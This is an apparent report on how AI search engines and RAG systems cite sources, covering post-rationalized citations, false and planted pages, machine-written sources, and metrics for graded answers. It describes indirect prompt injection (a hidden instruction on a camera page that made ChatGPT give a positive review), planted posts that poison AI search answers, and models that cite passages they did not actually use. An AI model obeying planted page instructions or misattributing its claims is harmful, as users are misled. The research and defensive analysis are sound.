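A citation is unfaithful if the model didn't rely on the source, even if the source supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which the citation must also support the claim. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may read "Berlin" in a document and cite it, or remember "Berlin" and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and the link are the same in both cases. Systems that add sources only after writing the answer post-rationalize by design.

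Researchers tested Command R+, a model built to write answers with citations, by copying a few words from a cited statement into another document and running the question again. A model that chooses citations by meaning should ignore the copied words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

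The paper concludes that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, but that figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited. The experiment also had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a model will often cite the same document again even if nobody alters it. They repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model and counted only citations attached to the same claim.

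In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages, compared with zero without the added words.

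This measures how easily matching words attract a citation rather than the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage did contain the words, so a model told to cite the passages might just be following instructions.

They also tested three search agents, including Search-R1, trained from the same model with rewards based mainly on correct final answers. None was significantly better, and one was 3 points worse on the web-page set. All the models read the same five passages and could not search, so the result may not hold for agents that choose their own sources. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

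### Removing or altering a source

A more direct test removes the cited source and measures how much less likely the statement becomes:

influence(d) = ln p(s | q, C) − ln p(s | q, C without d)

Here s is the statement, q the question, C the set of retrieved passages and d the cited one. Suppose the engine writes that the Millbrook library closes at four on Sundays and cites the timetable. These invented probabilities show what the test can and can't detect:

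| What the answer relies on | p with all passages | p without the timetable | Influence | Answer if every passage gives "six" instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timetable alone | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.25 | Six |
| The timetable, though a council page gives the same time | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Six |
| The timetable, though the model also remembers the time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Six |
| Memory | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Four |

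A large drop is good evidence that the source mattered, but a small one is ambiguous, because another page or the model's memory can supply the answer when the source is missing. Changing the fact in every passage distinguishes the last two rows, since only the model that relies on memory still answers "four".

*ProvenAI* (2026) applied the removal test to a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The answer was right and its citations matched the reference sources exactly. But removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its list of citations.

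Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used the alteration test on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a number in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. Among answers that gave either the old or the new value, but not both, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent kept the old one, which the model could only have taken from memory. This rate generally rose with model size within one family of models. When the four largest models kept the old value, they cited a passage for it 89 to 100 percent of the time, although the altered passages no longer contained it.

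The exact rates depend on the false value. For one model, 4.6 percent of answers came from memory when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200. Implausible dates evidently make a model less likely to follow the page. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model reported the false value, gave the one from its memory and added that the source seemed wrong.

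Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to detect memory-based claims without altering the sources. Each method had to pick the memory-based claim from a pair in which the other claim came from a passage, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Entailment checks were right 51 percent of the time on average, and removing single passages 61 percent. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, reached 79 percent. Even these methods mostly detect what a model has memorized, rather than what it used to write the claim. Of 220 claims that one model could produce without any passages, 191 still followed the altered text.

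The paper attributes the failure of entailment checks to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the claims the models made from memory, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction. The argument is stronger for ordinary searches, where the cited page does agree with the answer and even a perfect entailment check would find nothing wrong.

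A system can be designed to rely on its sources. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that reads a source in full before it answers and follows a separate procedure when the source is missing. When researchers asked it 50 questions and withheld the one paper each question depended on, it mostly declined to answer. With one of its models, it still answered about 13 percent of the time.

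### What a citation is worth to a reader

One view is that readers need only a source that supports the statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that such a source remains valid whichever model produced the statement. A reader who finds "four" in the library's current timetable has good reason to believe it, even if the model answered from memory. The agreement may also add confidence, since the model's memory and the page could be independent.

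What a language model learned in training is least reliable for new, obscure or recently changed facts, which are the ones people most need to look up. A model trained on a shop's old closing time may repeat it and cite an outdated page that confirms it. The web has so many pages that finding one that supports a claim proves little if the engine would have ignored pages that contradict it. A citation is stronger evidence when a different page would have led to a different answer.

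For a reader who opens the link, reads the passage and can judge the source, whether the page supports the sentence matters far more than whether the engine used that page to write it. Exact quotations make support quicker to check, and links added afterwards can be just as useful for this as markers written with the text. A reader who doesn't click learns only that the engine associated a page with the sentence. Training with a checker makes it more likely that the page supports the sentence, but doesn't reveal where the answer came from.

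Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. *CiteEval* (2025) proposes a special marker for such statements. This would tell readers which claims need an independent source, but the engine would first have to identify which claims came from memory. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, more than half of the claims flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages, even at the best setting.

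## Weak, false and manipulated sources

An engine can read and cite a page accurately and still repeat a false claim, as with the outdated directory page for the Millbrook library. Most of the checks described so far do little to catch this because they don't test whether the page itself is right.

### How a false caption becomes an answer

*Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, includes the case of a video that spread on social media with the claim that it showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover, England. The video appears to show a crowded beach in Goa, India. When Full Fact searched for a still from it with Google Lens, which finds web pages containing similar pictures, the AI Overview described "a group of people gathered on Dover Beach, a pebble beach" in England.

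A still from a viral clip probably matches few pages apart from the posts that spread it, so those posts dominate the results. Their captions all give the location as Dover, so the model receives no conflicting information. A reader of the original post would have had one warning, that the location was a stranger's claim on social media, and the overview omits it. The detail about pebbles may have come from the model's memory of Dover, and it makes the description more convincing.

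A Google spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that the visual search had returned pages and posts that combined the matching picture with false information, which the overview then used. Full Fact answered that the overviews were spreading the falsehood either way. Both points are fair, and Google's implies that a model that follows its sources more closely would be just as likely to repeat the caption. Bad sources don't explain every error, though. The overviews got at least ten clips wrong, and for four of them they repeated the false claim that was circulating online. For some of the others, they described video game footage as real.

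Company websites can cause the same trouble. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes checking a Texas entrepreneur's businesses shortly before publishing a story about him. One company's website claimed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil. The company legally existed, but its website was fictional. Reporters could find no trace of its chief executive, and the phone numbers listed online also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a medical practice. When few others have written about a company, its own website is likely to be the best match for any question about it.

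### Social media posts and other weak sources

Social media makes up a small part of what engines cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8 percent of all citations. Government sites received a third of the citations in that group, and social media sites, mainly Reddit and YouTube, received 8.8 percent, or about 2 percent of all citations. This average doesn't show how often engines cite social media in the cases that matter most, such as new rumors, which may exist only on social media for their first few days.

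From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters tested this by asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

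Publishing a fact check often helped. Every model that had described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave a correct answer afterwards. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real after the fact check had appeared. Grok corrected one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and the questions concerned claims that had already attracted fact-checkers. Most involved pictures or videos, so some errors probably came from misreading an image rather than from relying on a weak page. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developers' interface and given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company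 retested them. X did not reply about Grok. The objections limit what the test shows about consumer apps, although Google's retest came after the fact checks were online.

Chatbots seem to do better on established subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the models repeated the central falsehood on the sensitive civic questions. The recurring errors were more ordinary, such as giving an old figure as current or applying the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

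### Machine-written pages

Language models wrote a growing share of the pages that search engines can find. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and machine writing. Pangram rated 16 percent of the pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for pages cited by Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

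Before using the detector, the researchers tested it on 400 texts, half written by people before 2022 and half by recent models. It classified all of them correctly. In a second test, it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of the machine-written pages among those cited, and never mistook human writing for a machine's, about 23 percent of the cited pages would be machine-written.

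The second assumption is less secure than the perfect score suggests. Text from before 2022 can't include human writing polished with a chatbot. Many of the flagged pages on government websites were in PubMed Central, an archive of medical research papers, where such polishing seems at least as likely as a chatbot writing the whole paper.

Studies of AI Overviews that used other detectors give different figures. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* reports Originality.ai's results for 29,000 queries on health, finance, law and politics. Originality.ai sells a detector, and Ahrefs, which published *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, sells marketing tools.

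| Reported by | Engines | Machine-written | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 16% | 1.4% "possibly AI" |
| Lambert | AI Overviews | 10.4% | 15.2% unclassifiable |
| Ahrefs | AI Overviews | 3.6% | 87.8% a mixture of human and machine text |

The results in the last row depend heavily on the categories used. A detector with a category for mixed human and AI text finds such text almost everywhere, but many of the same pages are classified as human when the only options are human and AI.

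Engines might also favor machine-written pages. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that AI Overviews cited them more often than human-written pages of the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were missing from the ordinary results. In Lambert's figures, machine-written pages likewise made up a larger share of citations from outside Google's top 100 (12.8 percent) than from inside it (7.7 percent). One possible reason is that query fan-out produces narrow questions, and a language model can cheaply write a page for each. Ahrefs found practically no correlation between a page's share of machine text and its place among an overview's citations, so there is little sign that Google rewards such text directly.

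Machine-written pages can be accurate, and these studies don't establish how many were wrong. The clearer problem is that such a page may add no evidence, because an engine that cites it is supporting one model's answer with another model's text. Allaham and Diakopoulos, for example, found 28 flagged pages on Factually, a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool".

### Pages written to be cited

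Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means adjusting pages to make them more visible in written answers. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, reported in 2024 that changes such as adding statistics and quotations could make a page up to 40 percent more visible in an answer. Their experiment used pages already supplied to the model, so it did not test the harder step of getting the engine to retrieve a page.

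Later evidence gives less support to the advice being sold. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analyzed the pages that ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity cited for 602 prompts. They gave each page an influence score, which rises when the answer cites the page early and repeatedly and when it shares wording with the page. Pages in a question-and-answer format averaged 0.095, slightly below the 0.101 average for other pages. Chen and Koudas had also found no significant benefit from blocks of frequently asked questions within a website. Neither study rewrote any pages, so other differences between pages could have hidden a small effect of format.

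The same data suggest that a bad page could do more damage in some engines than in others. ChatGPT cited about seven pages per prompt, with an average influence score of 0.27, while Perplexity cited about 16, with an average of 0.06. The score measures how closely an answer resembles a page, not how much the engine relied on it, but an answer built from only a few sources has fewer others to offset a false one.

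Much GEO is harmless, and some is useful, as when a library puts its Sunday hours in plain text. But commercial pages can bring weak material into an answer. In research that The Conversation published in September 2026, the sources for an AI Overview on a conspiracy theory included a link to buy a prominent conspiracy theorist's book. Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That is accurate and explains the result, because the people who use a conspiracy theory's vocabulary most are often those who believe it.

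### Planted pages

A planted false page can change an answer only if the engine retrieves it and the model uses it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested how often both happen. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic every day for a week.

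Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a planted post and 28.8 percent repeated a marker the researchers had put in the text. Posts on nine of the ten topics made it into answers, all within two days. Posts on the tenth seem to have failed only because the services mistook its name for something else. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most, and DeepSeek never did.

These are high rates for 30 posts, but the topics were easy targets because no genuine page about them existed. The experiment doesn't show that a planted post could displace good pages on a familiar subject. Results also vary between parts of the web. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools searching the English-language web cited an invented concept within a week, while most other topics did not appear.

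In real cases, people also target subjects that few other sources cover, such as private individuals. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to confirm his claim to be a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million.

Governments spread false stories on a larger scale. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Search engines' summaries did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories,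 Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed, and DuckDuckGo's performed somewhere in between.

With only 30 questions, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results don't show that state propaganda generally dominates these systems. However, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. For Anthropic's Claude, state-aligned sources appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones.

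Google disputed NPR's method, saying that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links and that the questions were rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Rare questions are a poor basis for an overall error rate, but they are also where a planted story is most likely to succeed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta responded mainly by describing how they intend their models to behave.

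Some engines are more exposed to planted pages than others. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, sorted citations by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on that kind of site. A party's own website has a high barrier, while an open platform has a low one. They studied 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which differed in how often they cited low-barrier sources. When an answer cited few primary sources, the search behind it had usually returned few, which suggests that the weakness comes from the search rather than the model's choice among the results. Answers about ruling parties relied more on low-barrier sources than answers about the opposition. The study measured only the opportunity for manipulation and did not test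 it by planting pages.

### Instructions hidden in pages

A page can also contain text meant for the model rather than for human readers. The model receives the passages in the same text as its instructions, so it may follow a sentence in a passage as though the developer had written it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. People may never see the sentence, because a page can hide it in invisible type that the text-extraction software still picks up.

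In December 2024 *The Guardian* gave ChatGPT's search tool the address of a mock product page for a camera and asked whether the camera was worth buying. When the page contained a hidden instruction to give a favorable review, the reply was entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were bad. The test is now two years old, and because the newspaper sent the model straight to the page, it does not measure how often an ordinary search encounters such text. The risk is greater for search agents, since they open many pages that the user never sees and a planted instruction can redirect their next step.

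### Defenses and their limits

#### Treating page text as data

Developers can mark where each passage begins and ends, tell the model to treat its contents as information rather than instructions, and train it on examples where it should ignore an embedded command. Software can also remove invisible text before the model reads the passage. But the model learns only a tendency to separate data from instructions, so an unusually worded command may still get through. The distinction is also less clear when a user asks for help following the steps on a page. This defense doesn't catch false statements either, so a model that treats the Dover caption purely as data will still report that the beach is in Dover.

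#### Rating the sources

An engine can prefer pages from publishers with a good record. Some research systems try to judge authority from the page itself. Mochizuki and Noguchi describe one, AuthGR, that scores the text together with a screenshot, taking account of the layout and the amount of advertising. They point out that an attacker can imitate all of these features. A Russian operation known as Doppelganger created more than 700 fake news websites that copied the designs of real ones.

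Rating the publisher is harder to manipulate, but it covers less of the web. Outside the 25 most-cited sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 59 percent of websites were cited only once, and no human team could assess them all. A rating for a whole site also means little on YouTube or Reddit, where anyone with an account can publish. Strict ratings would also exclude a small local page even when it is the only correct source.

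#### Looking for agreement

Suppose that five pages each have a 10 percent chance of giving the same wrong closing time for the Millbrook library. All five will be wrong in one case out of 100,000 if they are independent, but in one case out of ten if four of them copied the fifth. Agreement between pages is therefore valuable only when the engine can tell copies from independent reports, and false stories usually spread by copying.

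NPR's test included a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The claim came from a video impersonating the French magazine *Le Point*, and a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then amplified it. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in *Le Point* and did not add until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

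Counting the pages that support a claim can even help an attacker. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite experiments in which models tended to favor the claim with more documents behind it, although the minority claim could still appear in answers. Another system they describe, TrustRAG, identifies malicious documents by grouping similar ones and comparing them with what the model learned in training. That should work for long-established facts but offers little protection on events too recent to be in the training data.

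#### Supplying checked evidence

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, found that giving models carefully selected evidence improved their fact-checking more than extended reasoning or built-in web search did. Similarly, when Full Fact repeated its questions, models often corrected themselves by citing the new article. However, someone has to check the rumor first, and until then only the rumor is online. This work is also growing, and AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026).

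#### Declining to answer

When the only sources are thin, an engine can show ordinary links or say that it found no reliable information. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of NPR's questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for those too. This kind of fix removes errors one at a time, and only after somebody reports them.

Developers have commercial reasons to let their chatbots answer even when sources are weak. The Decoder reported that by August 2025, the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's regular test had stopped declining questions. They repeated false claims in 10 to 57 percent of cases, with Claude the lowest and Inflection's model the highest. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions cited no source. These tended to answer longer, more complex and riskier questions.

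## Measuring the quality of a sourced answer

Researchers have at least half a dozen ways to score a sourced answer, and the same answer can get nothing on one measure and more than 80 percent on another. Suppose somebody asks, "When is the Millbrook library open on Sundays, and what should I know before I go?" The library is in fact open from noon to four. An engine replies with four sentences and three citations:

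| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library is open on Sundays from noon to five." | An old directory | Fully | No, it closes at four |
| "It closes on holiday weekends." | The library's home page | No, the page doesn't mention holidays | Yes |
| "Parking is free, and the entrance is on Mill Street." | The town's parking page | Partly, it gives only the parking | Yes |
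| "You can return books through the slot by the door." | None | No page to check | Yes |

### Correctness against a reference

The simplest test compares the reply with a reference answer prepared in advance. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the reference is "noon to four", this reply gets 0. A grader can also divide the reference into parts:

correctness recall = parts of the reference that the answer contains / all parts of the reference

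The reply gives the right opening time but the wrong closing time, so it scores 1/2. Both versions ignore the citations and are hard to apply to questions with many acceptable answers.

### Citation recall and precision

The usual definitions come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support

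citation precision = (T_full + T_part) / N

- N is the number of citations in the answer.
- T_full is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own.
- T_part is the number that support part of a statement, counted only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

The rule for T_part gives credit to answers that combine sources. If a sentence claims that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count. Under these definitions, almost every statement about the world needs support, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions are remarks such as "Would you like to learn more?"

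In the library answer, only the first sentence has full support, so citation recall is 1/4 and citation precision is 1/3. The parking page adds to neither score because no other citation covers the entrance. An engine could get high recall by citing every page on the web, or high precision by citing only once. Evaluators therefore often combine the two measures in their harmonic mean, F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.29 here.

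Liu and colleagues had 34 people grade the replies four early answer engines gave to a set of 1,450 questions in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence, a measure called citation precision. Graders tended to find engines with higher precision less useful (a correlation of −0.96), although four engines are too few to establish a general pattern. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made sentences easy to support but often irrelevant to the question.

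Human grading is slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for cited answers. ALCE uses an entailment model to check whether the cited passages imply each sentence. The model cannot recognize partial support, so it gives lower precision scores than people do. Newer methods often use a general language model instead, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025).

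Whole sentences are also a rough unit for judging citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims, where one citation supports both claims and another supports only the second. ALCE treats the second citation as redundant, even though a reader would find it reasonable.

TREC, the US evaluation program described earlier, gives partial credit. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, assign 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save labor, assessors check only the first citation of each sentence:

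weighted precision = total points / number of citations checked

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences

The library answer has 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, so its weighted precision is 0.5 and its weighted recall is 0.375. If the engine deleted the useless citation to the home page, precision would rise to 0.75 and recall would not change. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* when they had a language model remove unsupported citations from their system's answers. In their own tests, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24 percent of the sentences had no citation left.

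### Atomic claims

A checker can be more exact if it first splits the answer into atomic claims. Usually a language model rewrites each sentence as separate assertions that make sense alone, replacing "it" with "the Millbrook library", for example. A judge then checks each one:

claim support = claims that the cited page supports / all claims

The library answer has six claims: the opening time, the closing time, the holiday closure, the free parking, the location of the entrance, and the book slot. Three are supported by their cited pages, so the score is 1/2. FActScore, a well-known measure of this type, measures the share of claims that are factual, which would give the answer 5/6.

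That high score shows the main weakness of counting claims. The wrong closing time lowers the score no more than a wrong street name would, and the engine could raise it to 7/8 by adding two obvious facts, such as that the library lends books. The score also depends on how finely the model splits the sentences into claims.

### Nuggets

None of the citation or claim measures penalizes an answer for leaving something out. Nuggets do, because graders decide in advance which pieces of information a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes how TREC separates vital nuggets, which a good answer must have, from "okay" ones, which are useful but not essential. The main score is strict:

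vital recall = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

Suppose the library question has three vital nuggets (the opening time, the closing time and the holiday closure) and two okay nuggets (the free parking and the upper floor's Sunday closure). The reply contains two of the three vital nuggets and three of the five overall.

This score ignores citations. RAGTIME, another TREC track, uses a stricter rule that counts a nugget only if the sentence containing it is supported by its own citations, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). Under this rule, the holiday closure no longer counts, and the library answer's score drops to 1/3.

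| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the reference answer | Wrong closing time | 0% |
| Citation recall | 1/4 | 25% |
| Citation precision | 1/3 | 33% |
| Vital nuggets in supported sentences | 1/3 | 33% |
| Weighted recall | 1.5/4 | 38% |
| Weighted precision | 1.5/3 | 50% |
| Atomic claims supported | 3/6 | 50% |
| Vital nuggets | 2/3 | 67% |
| Atomic claims that are true | 5/6 | 83% |

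The first row matters most to someone who only wants to know when to leave the library, while citation recall matters more to someone who plans to check the links.

### Abstention

The library question has an answer, so the reply reveals nothing about what the engine does when there isn't one. Testing that takes questions such as "When does the Millbrook library's swimming pool open?", for a library without a pool. Two rates are needed:

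correct abstention = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

false abstention = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

An engine that declines every question gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second. How heavily to penalize a wrong guess is a separate choice, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues.

Abstention also complicates other comparisons, because an engine that skips hard questions could look better on the rest, although Liu and colleagues did not find this in their data. One of the four engines tested in 2023, NeevaAI, gave no written answer to 22.7 percent of the questions, because it showed its answers on an ordinary results page that was useful without them. The others declined less than 0.5 percent.

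### What TREC found

The TREC 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation combined several of these measures. Systems answered long questions, called narratives, in up to 400 words each. A language model wrote the narratives from clusters of related search queries, so they resemble research requests, but no user typed them.

For each narrative, several language models extracted nuggets from the relevant documents, and one of them, GPT-4.1, merged the lists. Human assessors then rewrote or split some nuggets and adjusted their importance ratings. One vital nugget for the narrative about sport was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. Either people or GPT-4.1 then checked which nuggets each answer contained.

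With human grading, the best of 20 runs fully covered 39 percent of the vital nuggets. With GPT-4.1 matching the same nuggets to a larger set of runs, the best reached 50 percent. A more generous measure asks whether an answer fully covers at least one nugget for each part of the question, and the best run did this for 70 percent of the parts. These results from Upadhyay and colleagues show how five runs did on coverage and on citation support (weighted precision):

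| Run | Vital nuggets, human | Vital nuggets, automatic | Support, human | Support, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 39% | 48% | 36% | 50% |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 37% | 50% | 37% | 58% |
| combined | 32% | 42% | 42% | 56% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 19% | 26% | 79% | 87% |
| no-llm-refined | 6% | 12% | 84% | 95% |

The run with the best citation support had the worst coverage. Its name suggests that it assembled its answers without a language model, and text copied from a source is easy to support. Automatic grading gave higher scores than human grading in every row, by 6 to 21 points. The nugget scores cover 22 narratives and the human support scores cover 17, so small gaps between runs mean little.

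#### Higher scores in 2026

The 2026 track raised the limit to 1,024 words and moved to a collection of more than 550 million documents. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report the share of vital items covered. The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the items to the answers in all three cases:

| Who wrote the list of items | Narratives | Best result | Median run |
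|---|---|---|---|
| People, using their own intuition | 17 | 89% | 72% |
| People, using documents | 25 | 73% | 49% |
| A language model | 25 | 67% | 16% |

Two of the 25 narratives had no vital nuggets in the human list, so the highest possible score in the second row was 92 percent. The best systems clearly cover more than in 2025, but the longer limit makes it impossible to tell how much they improved. Within each question, longer answers tended to cover more. The average correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 for the first list and 0.72 for the list written by a model.

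An answer's coverage score can depend more on the list of essential facts used to grade it than on the system that wrote it. The answers submitted by Irankhah and colleagues contained 46 percent of the essential facts, or "vital nuggets", that people wrote and 8 percent of those a model wrote for the same questions. A claim that an engine "covers half of the essential facts" is therefore hard to interpret without the list.

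Readers may also prefer an answer that covers less. Human assessors compared two systems built by Zendel and colleagues, one based on the open-weight model GLM-5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They favored the GLM-5 system on 13 of the 17 narratives in the first group, although it covered less of the list. On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 system covered 25 percent of the vital items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other systems, while the Sol system covered 75 percent and won six of 14.

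GLM-5's answers were shorter and had simpler sentences, but these differences did not predict which narratives it won. In the second group, assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing answers. The Sol system had the higher rating in that group, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How well automatic grades agree with human ones

Writing nuggets for one question entirely by hand took TREC assessors about two and a half hours, and editing a machine-written list took about one, according to *The Great Nugget Recall*. The paper compared fully automatic grading with human grading for 45 runs from the 2024 track. It used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of runs:

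τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

With scores averaged over all questions, τ was 0.887 when people had edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers. Ignoring ties, the two gradings put about 6 percent of the 990 pairs in opposite orders. When people had also written the nuggets from scratch, τ was 0.727, in a comparison of only 20 questions. When calculated for each question separately, τ averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, so the gradings disagreed on the order of about a quarter to a third of the pairs.

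Errors in grading individual answers partly cancel out over many questions. In the 2025 track, the best automatic relevance grades, on a five-point scale, matched the human grade for only 34 percent of passages. Even so, automatic and human grades ranked whole retrieval runs in much the same order.

High agreement can also come from including many weak systems that any grader would put last. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, cite an analysis in which agreement (τ) fell from 0.89 across 75 systems to 0.51 among the top 20. Their own method of writing nuggets did not show this drop when they compared only the submissions each group considered most important, but its agreement with fully human grading was only 0.505 before that restriction.

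Automatic grading is therefore good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones over a few dozen questions, but it cannot reliably tell which of two leading systems is better. A single grade is also weak evidence about a single answer, and *The Great Nugget Recall* calls the method inadequate for finding faults in individual answers. Agreement on rank doesn't validate the percentages either, since a judge that adds 15 points to every system's score would still put the systems in the right order.

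### Checking the judge

To validate a judge model, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and compare the results. Some tests compare only the final rankings. TREC Auto-Judge, for example, evaluates judges by Kendall's τ against the official TREC results. Comparing individual grades reveals more about the judge's errors.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades for citation support with those of human assessors. The two gave the same grade to 56 percent of 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. Chance alone would have produced about 34 percent agreement, given how often each used the three grades. Agreement rose to 72 percent on another set of questions, where assessors could see GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own. Part of that increase may come from assessors accepting GPT-4o's grade.

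GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors. It found no support in 18 percent of the pairs, while they found none in 35 percent. It sometimes treated related things, such as police and security specialists, as the same, or overlooked the end of a sentence. It also gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme.

The human assessors made mistakes too, mostly by missing text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Another person regraded 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors, and agreed with GPT-4o more often. In the sample from the 6,742 pairs, that person agreed with GPT-4o in 51 percent of cases and with the original assessor in 31 percent.

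#### Correcting an observed rate

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, the auditor can correct the overall result. Let p be the share of sentences with full support according to human graders. The judge accepts a share t of these sentences, and it wrongly accepts a share f of the others. The rate it reports is then

observed = t · p + f · (1 − p), and so p = (observed − f) / (t − f)

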